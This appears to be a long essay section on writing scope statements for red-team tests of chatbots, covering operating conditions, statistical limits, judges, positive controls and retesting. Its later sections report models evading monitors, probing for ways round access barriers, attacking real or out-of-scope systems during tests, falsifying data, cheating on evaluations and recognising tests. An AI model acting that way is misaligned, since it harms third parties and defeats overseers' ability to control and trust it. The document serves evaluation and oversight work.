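Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed writing ODDs for AI systems in general. She argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for evaluators to assess its risks without defined operating conditions. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard procedure for certifying a generic vehicle.

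Her proposed ODD covers the application, the people involved, the interfaces, the assets at stake, and protected characteristics such as age, language and health status. Evaluators must consider every category, even those they don't expect to pose a risk. That rule would suit red-team reports too, because a developer that considered only the conditions it thought risky could leave out language without noticing.

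An ODD names the operating conditions, sets limits on them and states what the system does when those limits are exceeded. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, gives the example of a hospital robot. The robot may be physically able to cross a crowded corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it. In a dim corridor, it is allowed to continue only below a set speed. Once the robot leaves its ODD, the guarantees that depend on it no longer hold, and the system restricts the robot's plan or hands over to a person. Similarly, a chatbot could pass a patient to a nurse when a conversation grows longer than any the testers tried.

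An ODD also belongs to one driving feature, not to the whole vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to replace "The ADS" (automated driving system) with "An ADS feature" in UN guidance on operation outside the ODD. A scope statement should similarly cover one configuration of a product rather than a model in general. Another UN proposal would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This documentation comes close to a scope statement because it describes the limits of the test as well as those of the vehicle.

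### Attackers choose the conditions

The comparison with driving fails when someone attacks the system. A car's poor performance in fog doesn't make fog more likely, but an attacker who learns that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations will start long conversations. The European Commission's rules cover foreseeable misuse and simple unauthorised activation, but they mostly deal with conditions that nobody has chosen in order to make the car fail.

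Suppose a chatbot gives harmful help in 0.1% of attempts within its tested conditions and in 30% of attempts outside them. If 1% of attempts fall outside the tested conditions, attackers' average success rate is about 0.4%. An attacker who knows about the gap will make every attempt outside those conditions and succeed 30% of the time.

A tested limit restrains attackers only if the product enforces it. If testers stop at 20 turns and the product also ends every conversation at 20, nobody can hold a longer one. If the product allows 200 turns, the 20-turn limit applies only to the test. A scope statement should say which limits the product enforces.

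ODDs for vehicles are also easier to write. Experts usually write them by hand. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) warns that this gets harder as systems become more complex, and proposes deriving ODDs from data instead. A chatbot's developer could use its logs to learn how long conversations run and which languages people use, but the logs can't show what a future attacker will try.

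### The claim and the tested system

Suppose a developer sells a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines. Ten testers make 30 attempts each to get dangerous dosing advice from it. They type in English, with at most 20 turns per attempt and no tools, and the production safeguards are on. None of the 300 attempts succeeds.

A scope statement for this invented test needs twelve fields: the claim, the tested system, the conditions with their ranges, the populations, the test budget, the trial unit, the counts, the scoring rule, the positive control, the untested conditions, the linking assumption and the date of validity.

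The claim determines how much evidence the developer needs. Kaur calculates that a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent prompts without a failure. Comparing two models takes far more prompts: testers need about 3,679 for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often as an old one (0.5% instead of 1%). The developer's 300 attempts, if independent, could support the claim that the success rate is probably below 1%, but not the claim that the assistant is safer than last year's. If the developer never stated the claim, a reader might assume the attempts supported the second one.

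A scope statement should also specify what kind of defence was tested. Khlaaf notes that in computer security a red team tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to an attack, while language-model exercises mostly probe for harmful outputs. A language-model exercise that finds no harmful outputs doesn't show that the developer's staff would notice an attack in progress.

A scope statement should identify the tested system, including the model version, system prompt, reasoning setting, harness and safeguards. Under European Commission rules, manufacturers define an identification number for a driverless vehicle's approved software. A chatbot developer could give each configuration it tests a similar number, so that nobody applies the result to a different one.

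Small technical differences belong in this field too. Feffer and colleagues ran one of their five target models in a quantized form, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and they warn that this may weaken its safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 models at 49 combinations of settings, including temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. The success rate with one reply per prompt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but with 49 replies per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one success rose with temperature. A customer who raises the temperature may therefore make a product easier for a persistent attacker to break, even if single-reply tests show no change.

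### Tested, allowed and excluded conditions

For each deployment condition, the developer should give the range and separate what testers did from what the rules allowed. A condition is tested if some attempts took place under it. It is allowed but not reached if the rules permitted it but no attempt took place under it. It is excluded if the rules or the test software prevented it.

"Up to 20 turns" does not make this distinction. Suppose that 180 of the 300 attempts ended within five turns, 96 took six to ten turns, and 24 took 11 to 15. For each range, the table gives the highest success rate consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence, assuming that attempts are independent.

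| Turns | Attempts that got this far | 95% upper limit on success in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 6–10 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 11–15 | 24 | 11.7% |
| 16–20 | 0 | No limit |

The rules allowed turns 16 to 20, but no tester reached them, so the test gives no direct evidence about those turns. Conversations longer than 20 turns were excluded. A reader who saw only "up to 20 turns" might assume that all 300 conversations ran for 20 turns.

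The distinction also helps the developer decide what to do next. More attempts would narrow the limit for turns 11 to 15. For turns 16 to 20, the developer should first find out why testers stopped, since they may have given up after repeated refusals or run out of time. Longer conversations need a new test with different rules.

A scope statement should distinguish conditions that testers were allowed to try but didn't from conditions that the setup excluded. For example, if testers could have used any language but all typed in English, Portuguese was allowed but untested. If the software accepted only text, images were excluded. Combinations of conditions, such as long conversations with images, need their own entries.

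A scope statement needs a separate field for the conditions not tested, because readers are bad at noticing what a report leaves out. Feffer and colleagues set a good example in their study of red-team instructions. They identified thirteen features of such instructions and state that they varied two in their experiment, recorded three others and left eight for future work.

The populations field describes the testers, their instructions and the users they represented. Suppose the ten testers had pharmacy training and played adult patients. Their result would be weak evidence about teenagers, or about a confused patient who phrases a dangerous question badly with no adversarial intent. Without this field, readers could assume the testers represented all of the product's users.

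A scope statement should give the test budget so that readers don't assume a more persistent attacker would also fail. If each tester made 30 attempts in 12 hours, an attempt took 24 minutes on average, and an attacker working at that pace would need 40 hours for 100 attempts. The budget should also include the attacker's access. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish attacks developed on the target from attacks developed on another model and then transferred. Testers who could only transfer attacks had a harder job than a customer who can practise on the product.

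### Trial units and upper limits

With zero successes, the upper limit is easy to calculate. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts, the one-sided limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. A two-sided interval uses 0.025 in place of 0.05 and gives about 1.2%, so the developer should state which kind it used.

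The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate could be far lower. But the test can't rule out a rate of 0.99%, and at that rate an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation is also wrong if the testers learned as they went. Each tester's 30 attempts then count as one campaign, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26% per campaign. Kaur adds that independent campaigns must each start from the beginning, with a different person or random seed and no information from the others. If the ten testers shared their findings throughout, they ran only one campaign, and the upper limit is 95%.

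The limits of 0.99% per attempt and 26% per campaign agree if attempts are independent, since 30 attempts at 0.99% each would succeed at least once 26% of the time. They differ when success depends on the attacker. For example, if a quarter of attackers always succeed and the rest never do, ten testers still have about a 6% chance of recording no successes, although 25% of attempts by attackers from the same population would succeed.

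Most tests probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each group of attempts have its own success rate. For ten testers with 30 attempts each and no successes, the limit depends on ρ, the correlation between outcomes within a group:

| Correlation within each tester's attempts (ρ) | 95% upper limit per attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
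| 0.5 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 26% |

A developer can't tell from a clean result which row applies, because ρ can't be estimated when every attempt has the same outcome. The developer has to take a value from another test or assume a pessimistic one. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent attempts. With ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is about 77, and this shortcut would give a limit of 3.8% instead of 2.2%.

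A scope statement needs separate fields for the trial unit and the counts. Without the counts, readers could take "no failures" in a tiny test as strong evidence. They also need to know what one trial consists of, so that they don't treat one person's thirtieth try as a fresh test.

### Scoring and positive controls

The scoring rule should define success, identify the judge and state how often the judge misses a success. If the judge catches a share t of true successes and flags none in the test, the upper limit on the true success rate becomes

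adjusted upper limit = original upper limit ÷ t

If the judge catches half of all successful attacks, the limit of 0.99% doubles to about 2%. Readers who don't know what fraction the judge catches will probably assume that it catches them all.

Testers can get t from a positive control but not from a clean test, which contains no known successes for the judge to catch or miss. In a positive control, they repeat the same procedure on a system with a known weakness. The share of campaigns that find the weakness estimates q₁, the chance that a campaign exposes an unsafe model.

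Suppose ten testers try an older version of the medicines assistant. It has a weakness that the developer has since fixed, and nobody tells the testers about it. Eight of the ten campaigns produce dangerous advice. Human raters read all the conversations and find 50 successful attempts, 45 of which the judge had flagged.

The judge therefore caught 90% of known successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. Using the lower figure raises the limit from 0.99% to about 1.3%. The correction assumes that the judge does equally well on the new version, which may not be true. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

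The detection rate of eight in ten also has a wide interval, from about 44% to 97%. Still, it shows that testers using this procedure can find at least one real weakness. Without the control, a reader couldn't tell whether the product was robust or the testers were unskilled.

The control does not show that the red team could find a subtler weakness. The rules for valet parking address a similar problem by requiring the manufacturer to specify the smallest road user the car can detect. Testers then place an object of that size on ramps, behind curves and in parking spaces. A red-team report should likewise describe the known weakness in general terms, including how hard it was to find.

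According to Kaur, if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the detection rate from a control looks more reassuring than it should. Readers also need q₀, the chance that the procedure produces harm from an acceptably safe model. This is harder to measure, but an upper limit is enough for a cautious calculation.

### Linking assumptions and dates

Kaur's counterexample showed that a test that finds no failures places no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless some assumption links the two. A scope statement should state that assumption by naming the tested and untested conditions, giving a reason to expect the same result in both, and describing evidence that would prove the assumption wrong.

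The developer might expect its result to hold for turns 16 to 20 because its output filter checks the whole conversation before each reply. It could test this by asking testers to continue conversations that already have 15 turns. If the filter misses harmful advice that it catches in shorter conversations, the assumption is wrong. If the developer doesn't state its assumption, readers have to make their own, often without realising it.

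The date of validity states when the test took place and which changes would make the result out of date. For automated valet parking, the European Commission requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain (ODD). A chatbot developer could commit to repeating part of its test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or a filter. Without this field, a customer might apply the result to a product that has changed since the test.

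### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields for red-team tests that find no failures. Developers would complete it once per model for each category of harm. It covers the statistics in more detail than the official guidance does. The table groups the fields and shows the entries for the medicines assistant where possible.

| Part of the template | Fields | Invented test |
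|---|---|---|
| Subject | Harm category with its threat model; elicitation procedure | Dangerous dosing advice; adaptive campaigns |
| Counts | Trial unit; sample size; failures; replies per prompt | Campaign; 10; 0; 1 |
| Dependence | Correlation within groups; effective sample size | Assumed 0 between campaigns; 10 |
| Upper limits | Exact limit; limit adjusted for dependence | 26% per campaign; the same if campaigns are independent |
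| Power | Smallest effect worth detecting, chosen in advance; chance of detecting it | A 26% success rate per campaign; 95% |
| Weight of evidence | Evidence threshold; q₁; q₀; evidence per trial; total shift in the odds; claim supported | q₁ about 80%; q₀ not measured, so the shift is unknown |
| Generalisation | Distance from real use; consistency across rewordings; success of unfamiliar attacks; whether the harm is too rare for this kind of test | Not measured |

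The statistical power fields show how little ten campaigns can detect. If each campaign had a 10% chance of succeeding, there would still be a 35% chance that all ten failed.

The evidence threshold is the factor by which a clean result must reduce the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur derives it from the costs of the two possible mistakes:

threshold = 1 ÷ (loss ratio × starting odds)

The loss ratio is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying an acceptable one. A regulator who sets that ratio at 100 and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe needs a failure-free test that reduces those odds to 1 to 100. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, this takes 915 independent prompts. A failure-free test of 300 prompts would reduce the odds only to about 22 to 100.

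For very rare harms, no affordable test may be large enough to settle whether a model is safe. Consider a developer who can run at most 100,000 independent trials, where an acceptable model would fail half as often as an unsafe one. If the unsafe model's failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by less than half. Kaur advises developers in this position to say that clean tests can't settle the question and to describe the other evidence they rely on.

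The template has no fields for turns, tools, modality, user group or scoring rule, even though Kaur stresses that the failure rate depends on the scoring rule. A careful developer could mention some of these under the threat model or the elicitation procedure, but another could complete all 22 fields without stating how many messages testers sent. The template would work well as a statistical attachment to a scope statement.

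Kaur believes that laboratories already have most of the required data when they run a test. They need to keep it in detail. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of attack success rates were often ambiguous, and that flawed comparisons often could not be corrected afterwards without detailed logs.

### The complete statement

The developer of the medicines assistant could publish the following statement. Every entry is invented.

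| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Attempts like those described here rarely get dangerous dosing advice from this product. We make no comparison with other products. |
| Tested system | Web version 2.1, with the default system prompt, reasoning setting and temperature. All production safeguards were on. |
| Conditions and ranges | Text only, in English, with no tools. All 300 attempts reached turn 1, 120 reached turn 6 and 24 reached turn 11. None went past turn 15. The product allows 60 turns. |
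| Populations | Ten testers with pharmacy training played adult patients. Their instructions named overdoses and unsafe combinations of medicines. |
| Test budget | 12 hours and 30 attempts per tester, working directly on the product. |
| Trial unit | One campaign of 30 attempts. Testers learned from their own attempts but did not share notes. |
| Counts | No successes in 10 campaigns or 300 attempts. One-sided 95% upper limits: 26% per campaign, and 0.99% per attempt if attempts are independent. |
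| Scoring rule | Success means advice that a pharmacist would expect to cause serious harm. A language-model judge scored whole conversations. It caught 45 of 50 known successes in the control test. |
| Positive control | Ten other testers ran the same procedure on version 1.8, which had a weakness we have since fixed. Eight of the ten campaigns produced dangerous advice. |
| Conditions not tested | Allowed but not reached: turns 16 to 20. Excluded: longer conversations, other languages, images, audio, tools, the programming interface and users under 18. |
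| Linking assumption | We expect the result to hold for turns 16 to 20, because the output filter checks the whole conversation before each reply. We have not tested this. |
| Date of validity | Tested 9–20 November 2026. The result applies until we change the model, system prompt or safeguards. |

### What the hospital loses with each field

Suppose a hospital wants to offer this assistant to its patients for conversations of up to 40 turns, and the developer deletes one field from the statement.

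If the scope statement omitted the trial unit, the hospital would probably treat the 300 attempts as independent. If it expected 1,000 harmful attempts a year from attackers like the testers, it would then plan for at most about 10 successes. But if success depends entirely on who attacks, the same test result, with no successful attacks, is compatible with about 260 successes a year.

Without the counts, "no successes" could describe 3 independent attempts, with an upper limit of 63% on the success rate, or 3,000, with a limit of 0.1%. Leaving out only the upper limits would matter less, because the hospital could calculate them from the counts.

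If the developer deleted the conditions and ranges, the hospital would not know how few attempts went past turn 10. It could still learn from the list of untested conditions that no attempt reached turns 16 to 20, but it might assume that the testers had covered the first 15 turns evenly. If the developer deleted the list of untested conditions instead, the hospital could infer most of them from the ranges, but it would have to notice for itself that nobody had tried the programming interface, which it may need for its own software.

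If the scope statement did not describe the tested system, the hospital's programmers might replace the default system prompt and expect the same protection. If it did not name the populations covered, the hospital might offer the assistant on its children's ward. If it omitted the testers' time budget, the hospital would not know whether they had spent minutes or weeks, and so could not compare their effort with that of a patient who has a whole night to try.

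Allowing for the judge's misses raises the limit only modestly here, from 0.99% to 1.3%. The scoring rule's definition of success matters more. Advice that makes a patient ill but causes no serious harm would count as a failed attack, even though a hospital would still want to prevent it.

Without the positive control, the upper limits would stay the same, but they would apply only to how often testers like these succeed. The hospital would have no evidence that such testers could find a weakness.

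The remaining fields help keep people from applying the result too broadly. Without the claim, a salesperson could present the test as proof that the assistant is safer than a competitor's. Without the date, the hospital could still be citing the result two versions later. Without the linking assumption, the hospital might extend the result from 15 turns to 40 and not ask why it should still hold. The developer's stated reason covers only turns 16 to 20, so the hospital can see that it needs its own evidence for turns 21 to 40.

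## What stops a scope statement from being published or staying true?

Attackers can read a published scope statement too. They would learn from the medicines assistant's statement that no tester went past turn 15 of the 60 the product allows, and they might try their attacks after that point. A developer may also worry that listing so many limits will put off customers. Even a complete statement can go out of date when the product changes, and some of its entries may have been wrong from the start.

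### What attackers could learn

Publishing a list of untested conditions could help attackers, who can aim every attempt at a weakness they know about. But keeping the list secret may not delay a determined attacker for long. Suppose a chatbot has ten untested conditions, and under one of them 30% of attempts produce harmful help. Someone who makes five independent attempts under each condition, 50 in total, has about an 83% chance of at least one success under the weak one. Secrecy would also leave a hospital using the chatbot without the list it needs to decide what to test.

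Disclosing an untested condition also tells attackers less than disclosing a known weakness. If nobody has tested a conversation of 40 turns, attackers who read the scope statement can only guess whether the safeguards fail there. A developer that knows they fail at turn 40 has good reason to fix the problem before publishing the details.

The AAIMES Network post distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developer, who may need every detail of a vulnerability to fix it. The post advises evaluators to consider what a reader could infer from the information they share. If a set of test questions is too dangerous to publish, evaluators can explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps include a few artificial examples.

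The post does not sort individual fields. The table is one way to apply its distinction to the twelve fields of a scope statement.

| Fields | Public | Trusted bodies and the developer only |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, trial unit, counts, date of validity | Everything | Nothing further |
| Tested system | Version, settings and active safeguards | The thresholds at which filters block a reply |
| Conditions and ranges, conditions not tested | Turns, languages, input types and tools, both tried and untried | Conditions with a known weakness that the developer has not fixed |
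| Populations, test budget | Testers' expertise, hours, attempts and access | Exact instructions and attack software |
| Scoring rule | Definition of success and the judge's miss rate | The kinds of harmful reply that the judge misses |
| Positive control | Detection rate and how hard the weakness was to find | The weakness itself and the transcripts |
| Linking assumption | The reason, in general terms | How the filter reaches its decisions |

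The public column contains nearly everything the hospital needs. The difficult case is a condition under which the model has an unfixed weakness. The developer should not claim a clean result for that condition, but it can exclude the condition from its claim without explaining why.

### What a narrow statement costs the developer

A buyer who compares hypothetical report A ("No harmful outputs were found") with hypothetical report B, which lists its limits, may prefer the supplier of report A. This is a plausible conjecture, but no developer, auditor or regulator appears to have published evidence that buyers penalise narrower claims.

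OpenAI has published the unflattering results described earlier. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) gives transparency as the reason for sharing interim jailbreak scores. This shows that a company can publish unflattering results and still sell its product, but not how often other companies withhold theirs.

If every supplier had to fill in the same fields, a careful developer would no longer look worse for listing its limits. Buyers could require these fields in their contracts without waiting for a law. They could then easily see when one supplier had left the languages field blank and a competitor had completed it.

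Better evidence supports a different worry, that developers will optimise their models for a published test. The AAIMES Network says it is a well-established problem that test material ends up in models' training data, which is known as contamination. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar training material, so the network advises evaluators to withhold a large proportion of their test sets.

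That advice concerns test questions, not deployment conditions. A developer that knew a regulator always ended its test conversations at 20 turns could still train its model on 20-turn conversations and neglect longer ones. It is not known whether any developer has done this. A regulator could reduce the temptation by keeping the exact conversation lengths secret until after the test.

Evaluators can also build tests after a model's training has finished. OpenAI did this for two of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. One measured how often a model tried to get round a monitor that had just blocked an action. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The other measured how often a model looked for a way round a barrier such as an access error. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI could not have trained Astra on either test, but it could train later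 models on similar tasks.

A scope statement should say whether the test existed before training ended, and should report results on familiar and unfamiliar material separately. If a test is split evenly between the two, as Astra's fixed jailbreak test is, a combined refusal rate of 95% could mean 100% on familiar attacks and 90% on unfamiliar ones.

### Updates after release

In late November 2026, OpenAI's deployment safety page listed eight documents as updates, four of which were addenda or updates to earlier cards. GPT-6 Luna had an appendix on 22 September and updates on 7 and 29 October. A hospital that chose Luna in September could easily have been relying on outdated results by November.

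OpenAI reran its evaluations for the August versions of GPT-5.6 but referred readers to the July card for a description of the safeguards. OpenAI's earlier *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those in two previous cards. Readers can't tell from "largely" what changed. Even an identical filter may perform differently with a new model, because the new model may word its harmful replies differently.

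Comparisons with older models can also shift. In the July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from those in previous cards. It also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its simulation software too much. OpenAI handled a later change better. When it revised some of its alignment tests in September, it published Astra's results on the new tests, which gives readers a basis for comparing Astra with later models.

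Results sometimes appear well after a model update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on 27 October 2025, 24 days after OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI reported that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, so the older results probably made ChatGPT look less safe than it was. If the update had made the model worse, users would still have waited 24 days for published results.

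A product can also change while the model stays the same. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent differs from a chat assistant in its harness and interaction length, and probably in its tools. Applying Astra's chat results to dots would therefore require a linking assumption.

The following changes should trigger at least the retest beside them.

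| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New model version or further training | The whole test |
| Filter, monitor or account rule | All tests that ran with safeguards on |
| System prompt or default reasoning setting | A sample of every category of harm, including long conversations and tool use |
| New tool, language or type of input | New attempts under that condition, alone and combined with long conversations |
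| Higher turn limit | Attempts that continue from the old limit |
| New judge | Stored transcripts, scored by both the old judge and the new one |
| New attack technique in public use | Campaigns that use it, even if the product has not changed |

A scope statement needs an expiry date as well as a list of triggers because attackers improve even when the product stays the same (last row). There is no established interval, so the developer should choose one and explain the choice.

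For GPT-5.6, OpenAI promised continuous automated red teaming, and it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. It also tests newer models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. These retests can show that old attacks no longer work, but they provide little evidence about new ones.

A small retest after an update cannot fully replace a larger original test. The medicines assistant's original 300 attempts gave an upper limit of 0.99% on the success rate, if the attempts were independent. Sixty attempts on the updated version, with no successes, would give a limit of about 4.9%. The developer could combine the two sets only by assuming that the update made no difference, which is what the retest was supposed to check.

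### When a stated condition is false

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed misconfigured test environments run by third parties. In each case, the model's instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access.

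Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. According to Willison (2026), the three incidents involved six runs, and the earliest was in April, about three months before the disclosure. Anyone who had written "no internet access" in a scope statement for those tests would have believed it and been wrong.

Spot checks would probably have missed the incidents. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Checking the network is easier. Before each run, the test software can try to reach an outside address and stop if it succeeds. It can also log every outgoing connection, in case the settings change during the run.

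A scope statement should record how testers verified each important condition. "Network closed, according to the contractor" is weaker than "network closed, checked before every run, with no outgoing connections in the logs". The statement should also separate what the testers intended from what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) compares the July incidents with a test by AISI in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The models in the July incidents had internet access by accident, while AISI had given Mythos 5 access on purpose. The cyber safeguards were deliberately off in both cases.

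Safeguards need the same kind of verification. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The company then raised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings, though not above "low". If a developer believes that a filter is running when it is not, customers have less protection than the scope statement claims. Regularly sending the filter a message that it should block would reveal many such failures.

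Testers also need to check that a model did the task they meant to set. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes how CAISI searched its old transcripts for models that had exploited gaps between a test's purpose and its design. On one set of hacking exercises, models had looked up answers online. In at least 4.8% of logs from an internal CAISI benchmark, the model succeeded by cheating, crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing transcripts and setting clear rules about what a model may do. Both practices would help a red team show that its stated conditions held.

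ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic has since planned new rules for outside testers, stronger containment and monitoring, and an independent review with METR. In a later follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. It added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

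### When the model recognises the test

Even if every listed condition is accurate and matches real use, the model may behave differently in the test than in deployment because it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research looked for signs of this awareness in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. According to the Astra card, they appeared in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

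Astra otherwise did well in Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days to test Astra and concluded that, with so much awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where the model appeared to have internet access. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, AISI's result is weaker evidence about what it would do on a live network. AISI was still investigating this when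 OpenAI published the result.

A report can disclose awareness by giving its rate, the detection method and the reasoning setting, and by reporting results separately for attempts with and without signs of awareness. Suppose the medicines assistant showed such signs in half of its 300 clean attempts. The 150 attempts without them would give an upper limit of about 2.0% on the success rate, compared with 0.99% for the full set. Readers could then decide how much weight to give the other 150.

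OpenAI provided such a split for its replays of coding work by its own staff. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol in 2.8%. Across all tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so openly expressed awareness does not seem to explain Astra's better result.

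The method detects awareness only when a model writes it down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls the content of its written reasoning better than Sol does, so the true rate could be higher than 9.6%. The problem may be growing. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

Reports should therefore also include a measure of realism that does not depend on the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a "realism win rate", which measures how easily a judge can distinguish test transcripts from real use. The ideal is 50%, and OpenAI's comparable figure for Astra's coding replays was 42.6%, about the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol's. A good score makes it less likely that the model noticed the test, although the model may notice cues that the judge missed. If a model recognises nearly every test, its developer should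 limit the claim to behaviour under test and monitor real use for evidence about deployment.
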